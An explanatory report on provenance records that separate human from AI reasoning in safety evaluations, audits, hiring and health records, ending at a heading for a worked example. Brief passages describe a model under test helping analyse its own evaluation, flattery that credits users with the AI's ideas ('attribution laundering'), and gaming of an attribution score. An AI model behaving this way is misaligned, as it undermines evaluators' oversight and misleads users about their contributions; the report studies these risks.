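# Recording Which Reasoning Came from People and Which from AI in High-Stakes Decisions

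## What does it mean to record who did the reasoning?

A provenance record identifies which person or AI system produced each part of a decision, from what inputs, and when. Computing has had a standard vocabulary for such records since 2013, when the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, published a family of specifications called PROV. Its data model, *PROV-DM*, defines provenance as information about the things, activities and people behind a piece of data, which a reader can use to judge how far to trust the data. *Decision Provenance* (2018) extended the idea to automated decisions. It proposed recording the data flows that lead to a decision and the effects that follow from it, so that people could investigate the decision, question it and seek a remedy.

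A newer difficulty arises when a person and an AI tool reason out a decision together. Institutions now produce safety evaluations, audits, court rulings and policies this way, and the finished document rarely shows who framed the question, who thought of the main objection, or whether anybody checked the answer.

The AI tool is usually a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text that takes a written input (the prompt) and produces a continuation of it piece by piece. The same prompt can produce different answers, so the prompt alone is not enough to recover what the model wrote. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, defines an AI agent as a system that pursues a goal autonomously, using tools such as a web browser and repeatedly choosing its own next step. An agent's contribution therefore includes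 its actions, such as running searches and changing files, as well as the text it writes.

### The steps of a safety evaluation

Before releasing a new model, a developer usually tests whether it could do serious harm, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon. This testing has roughly seven steps. The table compares two imaginary evaluations step by step, and both teams could truthfully call theirs "AI-assisted".

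| Step | What it settles | Evaluation A | Evaluation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the risks | Which harms to test for | Staff decide with outside biologists | A model proposes a list and staff keep it |
| Designing the tests | Tasks, instructions, marking scheme | Staff write them | A model writes them and staff sample a few |
| Running the tests | What the model under test actually does | An engineer runs a script | An agent runs the script and repairs it when it breaks |
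| Scoring the results | Which answers count as dangerous | Two experts mark each answer | A model marks every answer |
| Interpreting them | What the scores mean for real danger | Staff argue it out | A model drafts the analysis |
| Recommending | Release, restrict or delay | Staff write the text and a model corrects the grammar | A model drafts the text and staff edit it |
| Approving | Whether the institution commits itself | An executive reads the full report | An executive reads an AI summary |

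Official guidance covers the middle steps of this list most fully. The draft guide AI 800-2 from NIST, the US standards institute, is mainly for technical staff who run automated tests. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) summarises the guide's three stages as setting objectives and selecting benchmarks, implementing and running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The International Network, which joins nine countries and the European Union, wrote its guide for outside evaluators and excluded the interpretation of results. The last steps vary by institution. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 4.6 reports that specialist teams tested the model and wrote a report, a separate team criticised the report, and the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive decided which safety standard the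 model required.

Some of the right-hand column is already ordinary practice. The Network's guide allows evaluators to use language models to improve prompts, grade answers and scan transcripts for cheating, provided people check a representative sample of the grades and scans. Under time pressure, Anthropic's staff used Claude Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the infrastructure for its own evaluation and to analyse the results. The company did not consider this a significant risk for that model, but it acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence the system meant to measure it, and that hurried teams may accept code they do not fully understand. A reader told only that the evaluation was "AI-assisted" would not know that the model under test had helped to analyse its own results.

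A graded scale helps a little. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) rates over sixty tasks in AI research from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it works end to end with little or no human involvement. Polishing a write-up, the AI's only job in Evaluation A, is a 1. Much of Evaluation B would be a 4, where AI completes most of the task from a high-level request and a person supervises and approves. The ratings are Epoch's own judgement, which it calls quite subjective. Rating each task separately is useful because an average over the whole evaluation would hide the steps where it matters most who did the thinking.

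Counting the words each party wrote would not show who did the reasoning. Ye (2026) points out in *When No One Owns the Judgment* that a person may write every sentence while the system shapes the central angle or the criteria, and that a system may write most of the text while carrying out a plan the person had already formed. The first kind of influence is indirect, in that one party's output leads the other to form an idea and then state it as its own.

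### Five documents and what a reader can learn from them

In a disclosure statement, authors briefly declare that they used AI and what they used it for, usually after the work is done. Writing one takes almost no effort, and it alerts readers to ask more. Both teams in the table could publish the same statement. Ye objects that the question "Did you use AI?" treats different kinds of help as equivalent. A peer reviewer would answer yes whether she had a model tidy the wording of her own criticisms or submitted a model's criticisms that she couldn't defend.

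An interaction log is the stored prompts, outputs and actions exchanged between people and an AI system. The Network's guide asks evaluators to keep full logs of the model performing the tasks and of any AI judge grading them. It also asks them to record the model version, provider and settings, because later readers may be unable to interpret the logs without these. Such a log shows exactly what the AI produced, but not how the person reasoned about it. The trade publication TechTarget gives the example of hiring, where AI tools now interview applicants, summarise the conversation and score it for a manager. An ordinary audit trail records the event, the time and the approval, but it may not show what the manager saw, what the summary left out, or what the manager checked before deciding.

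A decision record fills part of that gap. It is a note, kept during the work, of the choices made, the options considered, who proposed each and who accepted it. The Network's guide similarly tells evaluators to record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why they chose the final ones. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) uses the term for the record of a single decision on an unsettled question. It argues that organisations tend to keep the evidence and the outcome but lose the step between them. Later readers then read too much into the outcome and treat what was labelled "accepted" as "true". Brandes considers a record good if someone with only the record and the materials it refers to can explain the decision, see how far to rely on it, re-derive it (or see why that is impossible) and challenge it.

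Brandes also requires the record to be true, which nobody can establish from the record alone. A false record in the right form passes every automatic check, as Brandes confirmed with a constructed example. Timing matters for the same reason, since a note written a month after the decision may be accurate, but a reader cannot distinguish it from a rationalisation.

The provenance record links these materials to the parts of the result. In the design that *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* (2026) describes, an auditor can start from a claim in a finished document and look up which evidence supports it, which version of a model drafted it and which person approved or changed it. This provides much more information than a disclosure statement, but it still doesn't establish authorship. *Recursive Reasoning Exploration* (2026), which concerns mathematical research, says that timestamps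 and content hashes (short codes computed from a file, which change if the file changes) establish provenance rather than authorship. It calls for separate attribution for formulating the problem, drafting the argument, implementing it, checking it, interpreting it and accepting it.

People's own sense of who did what can also differ from the record. In *Who Shaped What?* (2026), a study of image editing with AI, one edited region could contain some decisions that participants credited to themselves and others they credited to the AI. Repeated revisions in the history might mean that the person was steering the result, or that they eventually gave up.

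In a sign-off, a named person formally approves a result and takes responsibility for it. A reader learns whom to hold accountable, but the signature alone doesn't show how much the signer read, and the two executives' signatures would look identical in the table.

### Provenance, explainability and detection

Explainability concerns why a model gave a particular output. Suppose an AI judge in a safety evaluation marks an answer as harmless. The provenance record would identify the judge's version, the marking scheme, the answer and the person who accepted the mark. That record would not explain why the judge chose "harmless" over "dangerous", and a full technical account of the model's computation would not show who decided to rely on the result, so organisations may need both. In its guidance *Documentation*, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO),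 asks for process-based explanations, which cover how an organisation designed and deployed its system, and outcome-based explanations, which make a particular result clear to the person it affects.

A provenance record lists a decision's inputs, but an AI system can retrieve ten documents, cite three and base its conclusion on a fourth that it didn't cite. *ProvenAI* (2026) therefore separates the documents a system nominally used from those its output was sensitive to. A log can identify the documents nominally used, but finding the ones that affected the output takes an experiment, such as removing a document and seeing whether the answer changes.

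Detection means guessing afterwards, usually from the text alone, whether AI produced it. Even a detector that made no mistakes would show only whether a person or AI wrote the words, so it would miss cases where a person wrote up a model's argument in her own prose. Checking the edit history has a similar limit. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026) notes that methods centred on the final text and its revisions are poorly suited to finding out who proposed a direction or introduced a constraint.

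### What the records are for

W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) lists several uses of provenance, including deciding whether to trust information, establishing ownership and checking that a process met its requirements. It also notes that people with different perspectives may record different information. When people and AI share the reasoning, the five most important purposes of a record are to trace errors, assign responsibility, judge whether two opinions are independent, let an affected person contest a decision, and give credit.

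The hiring case shows how much their needs differ. Suppose an applicant mentions eight years of warehouse work, the AI summary omits it, and the employer turns her down. An engineer tracing the error needs the transcript, the summary, the model version and its instructions, but not anyone's name. A court assigning responsibility needs to know which manager had authority over the decision and whether that manager could have opened the transcript. If the recruiter and the manager both rated her weak, someone checking whether they formed their opinions independently needs to know whether both read the same summary first. The applicant needs to know why she was rejected and where to send an objection, and a log of ten thousand lines would not help her. Credit for a good interview question belongs to whoever thought of it, but these materials may not identify that person.

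Existing formats are most useful for tracing errors. In the primer's example, a blogger suspects a mistake in a newspaper's crime chart. She traces the chart's provenance back to the step that combined a government dataset with a list of regions, and to the employee who did that step for his company. PROV already counts software, people and organisations as "agents" that can bear some responsibility for an activity, so it can describe an AI system without any change to the format.

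Responsibility is harder, because it depends on rules and expectations outside the record. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes a named person for every major decision about frontier AI, and a record, begun before anyone acts on the decision, of who supplied the evidence, who challenged it and who decided. Its stated aim is to keep committees from obscuring who made a decision, and it explicitly rejects making one person carry the blame for a whole institution's failure. Ye doubts that a trace of contributions can settle who is responsible, since it cannot show whether a reviewer has really adopted a judgement as her own. Imteyaz, Rifat, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) go further in *Nobody Did This*, arguing that treating accountability as a documentation problem overlooks the conditions that produce it. This is a fair objection to relying on records alone, but an institution with no records would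 be less able to hold anyone to account.

A person can also be responsible for an idea without deserving credit for it. According to Ye, a reviewer may properly submit a criticism that a model generated if she has assessed it independently, agrees with it and can defend it, and she is then fully responsible for it.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the European data protection law, restricts decisions with legal or similarly serious effects that a machine makes alone. According to the ICO's guidance, where Article 22 permits such decisions, people must be able to obtain human intervention, give their views and contest the outcome. But Brandes observes that nobody can contest a rule, an input or an authority that was never recorded.

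Independence is the least familiar purpose, and the one with the most measurement behind it. Institutions ask for a second opinion because two people who err separately are unlikely to make the same mistake. If both consulted the same AI, or two AIs with the same weaknesses, their agreement is worth less. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the loss among AI judges that choose the better of two answers. They used a standard formula for the effective number of independent judges:

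*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges always err together. Ten judges built from five smaller models had a correlation of about 0.21, which made their votes statistically equivalent to those of about 3.5 independent judges. This figure measures how much information the votes hold and doesn't mean that 3.5 judges could replace the ten. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were far more accurate, at 91 to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they counted as about 1.4 independent judges.

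Getting the second opinion from a different company did not help much in that study, because judges from different providers shared errors about as often as judges from the same provider. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had found that errors were substantially more correlated between models from the same developer, so the value of switching providers remains in dispute. Both works found more shared error among the more accurate models.

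It is much less certain whether people who consult these models inherit the shared errors. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave three older models 568 forecasting questions with known answers and found that their errors had a mean correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Spiro then looked at 179 questions that were open on the forecasting site Metaculus both before and after the release of ChatGPT. The human forecasts had moved towards the models' answers, but Spiro detected no pull from the models after allowing for both moving towards the truth. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and Metaculus forecasters are a skilled group who beat all three models comfortably. A busy reviewer in an audit firm or a ministry may rely on a model much more. To find out, an institution would have to record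 which model each reviewer consulted and whether the reviewer had written down their own view first.

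## Can a person's share of the reasoning be separated from the AI's?

Contribution attribution means assigning parts of a result, or shares of influence on it, to people and AI systems. Assigning parts is often feasible. For example, a safety team can note that a model wrote test question 14 and a biologist rewrote question 15. Assigning shares is much harder because it requires counting something, and what software can easily count has little to do with reasoning.

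### What counting text leaves out

A word count can mislead because, as Ye pointed out, a person may write up an AI's argument or have the AI write up their own. Counting edits helps only a little. *NIRVANA* (2026), a dataset of students writing essays with ChatGPT, includes a Human Edit Ratio, the student's share of all additions and deletions, so deleting ChatGPT's text counts as the student's work. As *NIRVANA* acknowledges, the ratio doesn't measure planning, having ideas or deciding whether to use what ChatGPT offered. A student who checks an AI paragraph closely and keeps it gets the same score as one who pastes it in unread.

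*AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026), a case study on climate change, counts themes instead. It matches sentences in an AI draft with sentences in the experts' final text, then calculates how much of the draft survived and how much of the final text was new. This is a reasonable way to judge how useful the draft was, but it can't show whether the experts kept a theme because they would have chosen it anyway or because it was already in the draft.

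A subtler score, which Xie and colleagues proposed in 2026, uses predictability. A language model gives each possible next piece of text a probability, and the "surprisal" of a text is high when the model finds it unlikely. If *x* is the person's prompt and *y* is the finished text, the human share is

*φ* = 1 − *I*(*y* | *x*) / *I*(*y*)

where *I*(*y*) is the text's surprisal without the prompt and *I*(*y* | *x*) its surprisal with it. A text with a surprisal of 100 without the prompt and 40 with it scores 0.6, or 60% human. The idea is that a prompt which makes the text easy to predict must have supplied much of its content. *Value Over Language Model* (2026) objects that a comparison with no prompt at all sets the bar too low, since even the least informative request describes a task.

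A more serious problem is that the score is easy to fool. Amin, Lu and Yin (2026), in *Likelihood Is Not Authorship*, added eight meaningless codes, such as PX-7A9-A11, to a prompt and told the model to copy them into a news article. Such a code is almost impossible to predict without the prompt and almost certain with it, so it greatly raises the measured human share. In one test, a headline plus eight codes scored as more human than a request containing the article's key ideas. For one model, the same articles averaged 85% human when the scorer saw the full prompt and 15% when it saw the prompt without the codes.

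A transcript cannot show whether a person wrote the prompt or pasted it from another AI, and better scoring would not change that. Suppose two people produce the same transcript, but one contributed 80% and the other contributed nothing. Any method that uses only the transcript must give both the same score, and even the safest score, 40%, is wrong by 40 points each time. Amin and colleagues proved that, in general, the worst-case error is at least half of the contribution in question.

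### How CoTrace follows an idea through a conversation

CoTrace, the method in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, uses the interaction log to look for the origin of each goal. Language models carry out most of the work in its four steps.

In the first step, a model splits every message into small actions, such as requesting, suggesting or providing code. It also lists the outcomes the conversation is supposed to produce. Each action gets the role of "shaper" if it proposes goals, ideas or requirements, "executor" if it carries out the work, or "other" if it does neither.

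The second step breaks each outcome into requirements, which are the smallest conditions that someone could check with a yes or no, such as "include a rest stop after lunch" in a travel plan. The software records when each party created, revised or deleted a requirement.

Next, the software looks for earlier turns similar to the one where a requirement first appeared, and a judge model labels the actions in them. An action has direct influence if it introduces, changes or justifies the requirement. It has indirect influence if it provides context that leads someone to formulate the requirement later, as a clarifying question or a draft with an obvious gap can. The judge scores indirect influence from 1 to 3 and direct influence as 4 or 5. It also scores later actions that carry out the requirement.

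The last step adds up the scores:

*M*(*p*, *k*, *r*) = Σ<sub>*a* in *A*(*p*)</sub> **1**[role(*a*) = *k*] × *I*(*a* → *r*)

Here *p* is the person or the AI, *k* is a role, *r* is a requirement, and *A*(*p*) is the set of *p*'s actions. *I*(*a* → *r*) is the influence score of action *a* on requirement *r*. The term in square brackets equals 1 if the action has role *k* and 0 otherwise, so the formula adds the scores of one party's actions in one role. Adding the results for all requirements gives a total for the whole outcome.

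The scores in this example are invented. A person and an AI are planning how to mark the answers in a safety test, and two experts must mark each answer separately.

| Action | Role | Influence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person asks for a marking plan that outside critics would accept | Shaper | Indirect | 2 |
| AI drafts a plan with one expert per answer | Executor | Indirect | 1 |
| AI warns that nobody would notice a single expert's mistakes | Shaper | Indirect | 3 |
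| Person decides that two experts must mark each answer separately | Shaper | Direct | 5 |
| AI rewrites the plan | Executor | Direct | 5 |

The person's shaping score is 2 + 5 = 7 and the AI's is 3, so the AI did 30% of the shaping. The AI also did all of the execution, with a score of 1 + 5 = 6. If the method did not count indirect influence, the person would get all the credit for the requirement, even though the AI's warning prompted it.

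The example also shows how much the AI's share depends on the scale. If the judge had given the warning a 1, the AI's share of the shaping would have been 12.5%. Adding the scores makes five weak hints worth as much as one decisive instruction, and it isn't clear why they should be. The researchers describe the scores as analytical estimates, not a true measure of responsibility.

### What CoTrace found

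The researchers applied CoTrace to 638 real conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. The AI accounted for 11 to 26% of the goal-shaping and nearly all of the execution. It rarely set the overall aim but contributed more as the goals became more specific. In the chat logs, it introduced about 33% of the requirements in academic writing, 38% in planning and 47% in data analysis. In a safety evaluation, specific requirements such as the pass mark or the cases to exclude can decide the result.

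Indirect influence often came from the AI's drafts. The researchers sorted 30 requirements that users had created and found that 18 were reactions to a draft, plan or other material from the AI. Indirect influence accounted for 25% of influential messages with an AI partner, compared with 15% with a human one. The researchers suggest that people working together acknowledge each other's suggestions and settle the matter within a few turns more often than people working with an AI.

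The same model's share of the reasoning can vary with how it is used. In simulations, the AI's share of the requirements rose from 31% to 70% when the simulated user gave only vague hints. It was 43% when the AI had to send a message before using a tool, and 25% when it could act without one. This second gap may partly arise because CoTrace counts only goals that someone put into words, so it may miss choices that an agent makes silently. The real conversations involved older models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, and today's agents work alone for much longer.

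In the user study, ten people planned a trip with an AI, rated each party's contribution from 1 to 5, looked at CoTrace's analysis and then rated again. They lowered the rating of their own part in carrying out the work by 1.8 points on average, which is the headline shift of nearly 2 points. Their ratings of their own part in shaping the goals moved by 1.0 point, but some rose and others fell, so the average change was only +0.2. The analysis therefore changed people's views of who had the ideas but did not consistently move credit to the AI. The participants were frequent AI users doing a familiar task, and the numbers on the screen may have anchored their second ratings. One participant objected that the tool had missed the mental work of choosing among the AI's options.

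Relying on an AI judge is another limitation. One of the researchers checked more than 500 of the extracted items by hand and found 92 to 97% correct, depending on the step. In six of the nine errors in the influence labels, the judge had attributed an action to the wrong party. The main patterns still appeared when the researchers deliberately corrupted up to 30% of the judge's outputs. But those errors were random and tend to cancel out over hundreds of conversations, whereas a judge that consistently favoured the user would shift every score in the same direction.

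When Claude 4.5 Sonnet replaced GPT-5.2 for the labelling step alone, the new scores for the user's shaping had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the original scores. With a small Llama model, the correlation was 0.63. This level of agreement is good enough to compare groups of conversations, but it would be a poor basis for deciding how much of one report a particular employee thought of.

### Do people remember which ideas were theirs?

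Asking the person would be simpler, and disclosure statements rely on this. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people can answer correctly. Its 184 participants came up with five short ideas for each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the oceans, then wrote a sentence explaining each idea. They had a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences, covering all four combinations of working with and without it. About a week later, without warning, the researchers showed them their 40 sentences mixed with 20 unfamiliar ones. For each sentence they recognised, participants said whether the idea and the wording had come from them alone or with AI support.

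| Idea | Sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI | Person | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Person | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

When people had written up an AI's idea in their own words, they usually claimed the idea as their own, so they did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Their confidence was 80 out of 100, and it was no higher when they were right than when they were wrong. Cases where a person has written up an AI's idea matter most for a provenance record. A reviewer who writes up a model's objection in her own words may sincerely report a week later that she thought of it.

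The task was easier to forget than most professional work because the ideas were about three words long, participants with the chatbot could only paste in its suggestions, and nothing depended on remembering. An evaluator who has argued about a threat for a month might remember better. But long projects can also obscure who wrote what. *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing* describes, from personal experience rather than data, revising a manuscript about twenty times, with AI edits in between, until the author could no longer tell whose phrases were whose.

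People may also never notice the source. Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *Who—or What—Told You?*, showed 101 people 84 trivia statements on mock-ups of six websites, three with AI-written content and three with human-written content. In a surprise test, the estimated probability of remembering that a statement came from an AI site was zero, compared with 12% for human sites. But participants hardly remembered the individual websites either, so they may have ignored sources altogether. The study also involved only reading, and people have less reason to track who said what when reading than when working on something of their own.

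Chatbots can make the two shares harder to separate by flattering the user. In *Dead Cognitions*, an essay written with Claude, Tuor (2026) uses the term "attribution laundering" for a model doing the intellectual work and then crediting the user with the insight. The essay doesn't measure how often this happens. If it is common, it would make interaction logs less reliable, as well as memories, because a later reader or an AI judge could take "your excellent point" as evidence that the idea was the user's.

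Even when people remember accurately who had an idea, they don't assign credit on that basis alone. *Value Over Language Model* cites a survey in which knowledge workers consistently gave an AI less credit than a human partner for an equivalent contribution. *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (Wei, Subbiah and colleagues, 2026) reports an informal survey of mostly heavy AI users, who felt work was theirs when they had led the process. One respondent who had reviewed the AI's output described the role as "in the loop, but I wasn't in charge". Others felt strong ownership of work they could not have produced without AI, such as an illustrated children's book.

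Logs can partly make up for faulty memory. In *Who Shaped What?*, the image-editing study, 14 of 20 participants rated their own contribution lower when the AI had suggested what to edit. Looking at the log reminded participants of exchanges they had forgotten, though it did not always change whom they credited. Zindulka concludes in a University of Bayreuth statement that students cannot realistically be expected to report their AI use from memory and should document the work from the start. The same advice would apply to evaluators and auditors, who may have to answer questions months later.

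### When the contributions cannot be divided

Ye doubts that each party has a separate share of the reasoning, as this report has assumed so far. In Ye's account, the person and the AI shape each other's goals, constraints and intermediate judgements, so the result can't be divided into human and machine parts. Ye calls this problem "contribution dissolution".

Tian and Narayanan (2026) give a mathematical example in *From Formulation to Articulation*. A person reformulates a problem, the new version allows an AI to prove a lemma (an intermediate result), and the lemma allows the person to finish the proof. The person's percentage of the reasoning would differ depending on whether it was measured by time spent, amount of text, number of steps, originality or importance. They conclude that a percentage has no stable meaning unless the person reporting it says what it measures, and that nobody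 needs one.

Economists do have a standard rule for dividing joint credit, the Shapley value, which averages what each party adds. With two parties it is short:

person's share = ½ [*v*(P) + *v*(P, A) − *v*(A)]

Here *v*(P) is the value of what the person would have produced alone, *v*(A) is the same for the AI, and *v*(P, A) is the value of their joint work. For example, if the person's work alone is worth 20, the AI's alone is worth 30 and their joint work is worth 100, the person's share is ½ (20 + 100 − 30) = 45 and the AI's is 55. If neither could have produced anything alone, the rule gives 50 each whatever happened in the conversation, so it can't show who did what in the most thoroughly joint cases.

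Applying the rule also requires knowing what each party would have done without the other. *From Citations to Contributions* (2026), which tries to divide the credit for a research article between its own content and the works it cites, abandons the Shapley value partly because nobody can observe such counterfactuals. An institution can do somewhat better by having the reviewer write down her own view before she consults the model, running the model separately on the same question, and keeping both answers. This gives a fair idea of what the conversation added, at least where someone can check which answer was right. It can't be done after the conversation, because the reviewer can't forget what the model told her.

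The dissolution argument is convincing against assigning percentages, but less convincing against identifying who contributed which parts. Even if two contributions depend on each other, it can still be true that the AI proposed a lemma and a person later checked it. Tian and Narayanan recommend describing such components where they are distinct, and otherwise giving a general account of each party's role. A short lemma may deserve prominent mention if it removed the main obstacle. They also distinguish origin from verification, so a lemma that came from an AI remains an AI contribution after a person has checked it.

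A small test of CoTrace illustrates Ye's earlier point that a trace of contributions cannot settle who is responsible. Two graduate students, acting as teaching assistants, reviewed the same student's conversation with an AI. They broadly agreed on how the student had used it, but one gave the work 0 and the other kept its original mark of 100.

Ye proposes instead that institutions set "judgment ownership checkpoints". They would choose in advance which judgements a named person must be able to explain, endorse, defend and correct. In peer review, these might include the paper's novelty, its weaknesses and the final recommendation. This requires much less than a complete history of prompts. But it depends on the person really examining the judgement, which is uncertain because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without adequate checking.

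### Which uses of a record survive?

Suppose a team and an AI settle on the pass mark for a dangerous-capability test over thirty exchanges, and the mark later proves too lenient. Suppose also that Ye is right and nobody can say whose judgement it was.

An engineer can still trace the error, and an outside critic can still contest the mark. Both need to see the exchange in which the mark changed and the reasons given there. Assigning percentages of the reasoning to the person and the AI would not help either of them.

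A person can also be held responsible for a decision even if their share of the reasoning can't be separated from the AI's, because shares of responsibility don't have to add up to 100%. An executive who approves a report that an AI mostly wrote is responsible for more than the part the AI didn't write.

Checking whether a second opinion is independent doesn't require working out shares either. If a second team saw the same AI's proposal before endorsing the pass mark, there is reason to treat the team's opinion with caution, however much the proposal influenced it. But the institution does need a record made at the time, because the memory experiments suggest that team members who had absorbed the AI's idea might honestly deny having done so.

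Credit is affected most, because a claim that the work was "70% human" would have to be dropped, along with any bonus or grade that depended on it. People could still get credit for identifiable contributions, such as noticing that the mark was too lenient. Copyright and patent offices also ask what a person contributed, so applicants still have to describe the human part, even if they can't put a number on it.

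## What should the record contain?

An institution can record which people, AI systems and documents contributed to each conclusion, even if it doesn't assign each a percentage of the contribution. The usual starting point is W3C's PROV vocabulary, which researchers have extended to cover AI.

### How PROV describes the past

PROV has three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a chart or a car. W3C also counts an idea as an entity, so a record can include a proposal that someone made aloud. An activity takes place over time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or piece of software with some responsibility for what happened. Seven core relations connect them:

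| Relation | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| wasGeneratedBy | An entity to the activity that produced it | Scores to the marking session |
| used | An activity to an entity it drew on | The marking session to the transcripts |
| wasInformedBy | An activity to an earlier one that supplied it with something | Writing the report to the marking session |
| wasDerivedFrom | An entity to another that influenced it | The final scores to the first scores |
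| wasAttributedTo | An entity to the agent responsible for it | The report to its author |
| wasAssociatedWith | An activity to an agent who took part | The marking session to the marker |
| actedOnBehalfOf | An agent to the agent it works for | The marker to the company |

The relations point from later things to earlier ones, so a reader can start with the finished report and work backwards.

Using something is different from deriving a result from it. In W3C's example, an artist mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas, so the painting would not normally count as derived from that paint. Similarly, an evaluator who reads an AI's draft has used it, but her report derives from the draft only if the draft influenced it. An institution can use PROV to record indirect influence, but PROV has no test for whether influence occurred and leaves that question to "unspecified means".

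PROV doesn't define any roles, as W3C explains in its primer, so an institution has to decide what "proposer" or "approver" means. PROV does let a reader check who made the record, because a "bundle" (a named set of provenance statements) can have its own author and date. This is useful if an AI tool compiles the record, because readers should know that.

### What PROV-AGENT and HAIDL add

PROV has no specific terms for prompts or model calls. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds them. When an agent runs a tool, the record links that run to any calls the tool made to a language model, and links each call to its prompt, its response and the model's name, provider and settings.

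Their example is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. A simulation scores the possible settings for the next layer, an AI agent chooses one, and each choice affects the next, so one mistake can spread through thousands of layers. If the agent makes a strange choice at layer 2, an engineer can retrieve the prompt and response, trace the choice back to the sensor data and find the later layers it affected. The researchers tested these searches on an imitation of the planned workflow because the live link between the sensors and the simulation was unfinished. They did not measure how often the searches led engineers to the right cause. A model's response may also include a plausible reason that had little to do with its choice.

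PROV-AGENT has no place for what a person thought of the response, or for the situation that led them to ask. Taufer, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Interactions as First-Class Data*, address this gap with HAIDL, the Human–AI Interaction Description Language. It stores each exchange as one object with seven parts:

*I* = ⟨*M*, *R*, *P*, *A*, *F*, *C*, *L*⟩

*M* is information about the record itself, such as its timestamp. *R* is the person's request, including what was on the screen when they made it, and *P* is the full prompt that the software built from it. *A* is the AI's answer, *F* is the person's feedback, *C* is the problem they were working on, and *L* describes the model. Separating *R* from *P* is useful because software often adds material to a request, so the person may not know everything the model received.

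HAIDL also treats an exchange as a step from one state of the work to the next, so a reader can see what the person did with the answer. It then uses explicit rules to interpret the data. For example, if the person asked for help just after their code produced an error, a rule labels the exchange "error recovery".

The researchers tried HAIDL on a computing course with 35 students and four assignments. In 37 of the 140 combinations of student and assignment, the student had access to the AI assistant but never used it. The students' saved code showed, at least roughly, which of them were managing well alone and which were stuck, but the AI log did not. The researchers counted code as successful if it ran without an error, even though it might still be wrong. Similarly, in a safety evaluation, a reviewer with an empty AI log may have formed an independent judgement or may not have reviewed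 anything.

HAIDL still leaves out much of what a release decision needs. Feedback is optional, and a person's next action doesn't reveal their reasons. None of the seven parts is dedicated to the approver, rejected options or the person's opinion before asking.

### Marking AI's part in health records

HL7, an international standards organisation, maintains FHIR, a format for exchanging health data. Each unit of data, such as a lab result or a care plan, is called a "resource". HL7's draft guide, *AI Transparency on FHIR*, requires a label on every resource that AI has produced or changed, even if AI supplied only one field. The system may also attach a provenance entry that records the AI's name and version, the prompt, the patient data the AI received and the person who checked the output.

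Any software can easily find the label, but it doesn't show how much the AI did or whether a clinician reviewed the AI's work. It also doesn't identify the model. A hospital that discovers a fault in one model therefore can't find the affected records from the labels alone, although finding such records is one of the guide's main purposes. It needs the provenance entries, which are optional. HL7 warns readers not to treat a missing entry as evidence that no AI was involved.

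HL7's guide does not cover detecting AI use, so the format depends on the system that produces the data to report it accurately. The guide also defines AI broadly enough to include any computer logic that might affect confidence in the data. As such software spreads, the label may appear on most records and give doctors very little information.

Health Samurai's *Agents on FHIR* (2026) summarises a meeting with the guide's editors that included a report of live use in two German practices with about ten doctors. The software transcribes speech and replaces identifying details, then a language model suggests entries for the health record. A doctor approves the entries before the software saves them with their provenance. The developer, Malte Sussdorff, was adding an "AI assisted" mark beside each affected field that doctors could click for details. He said the setup had taken about an hour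 with an AI agent and a day of implementation.

Sussdorff's team saves the transcription separately, with its own provenance, so a later reader can tell whether a wrong dose came from the transcription or from the language model. The guide has no instructions for chains of AI systems like this one, and its editors planned to declare them out of scope for this version.

### Labelling AI-written code

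Most programmers keep their code in a version control system such as Git, which stores each set of changes as a "commit" with an author and a message. The command `git blame` finds the commit that last changed a line. *Agent Trace* (2026), by the consultancy Thoughtworks, points out that the command doesn't show whether a person, an AI or both made the change.

The simplest remedy is to add a few lines to the commit message. *Documenting AI-generated code commits* (Spinellis, 2026) proposes standard headings for the tool, the model, the task, each prompt and response, and the AI's role. In Spinellis's example, a developer asks for a small space below a title, then a larger one, and both requests go into the message. The possible roles include design and analysis, so a developer can credit the AI with an idea even if it wrote none of the code. Spinellis expects people to often omit the AI's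 reasoning and some of its responses. Developers can also put this information in Git notes, which are attached to a commit but separate from its message.

Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), a draft specification from the maker of an AI coding tool, tracks the origin of code by line. Each record marks a range of lines as human, AI, mixed or unknown, and can include the model and a link to the conversation that produced them. To look up line 50, a developer uses `git blame` to find the right commit, then finds the range that includes line 50 in that commit's trace.

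The "mixed" category covers both a person editing AI-written code and an AI editing a person's code, which are very different divisions of work. The model and the link are optional, so a valid record can contain little more than "AI, lines 1 to 50". Cursor also leaves storage to each tool. The *agent-trace CLI* on PyPI, for example, keeps the records on the developer's computer and shares them through Git notes. Neither format has a standard field for who checked the code or why they accepted it.

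### A worked example: should the company release Heron?

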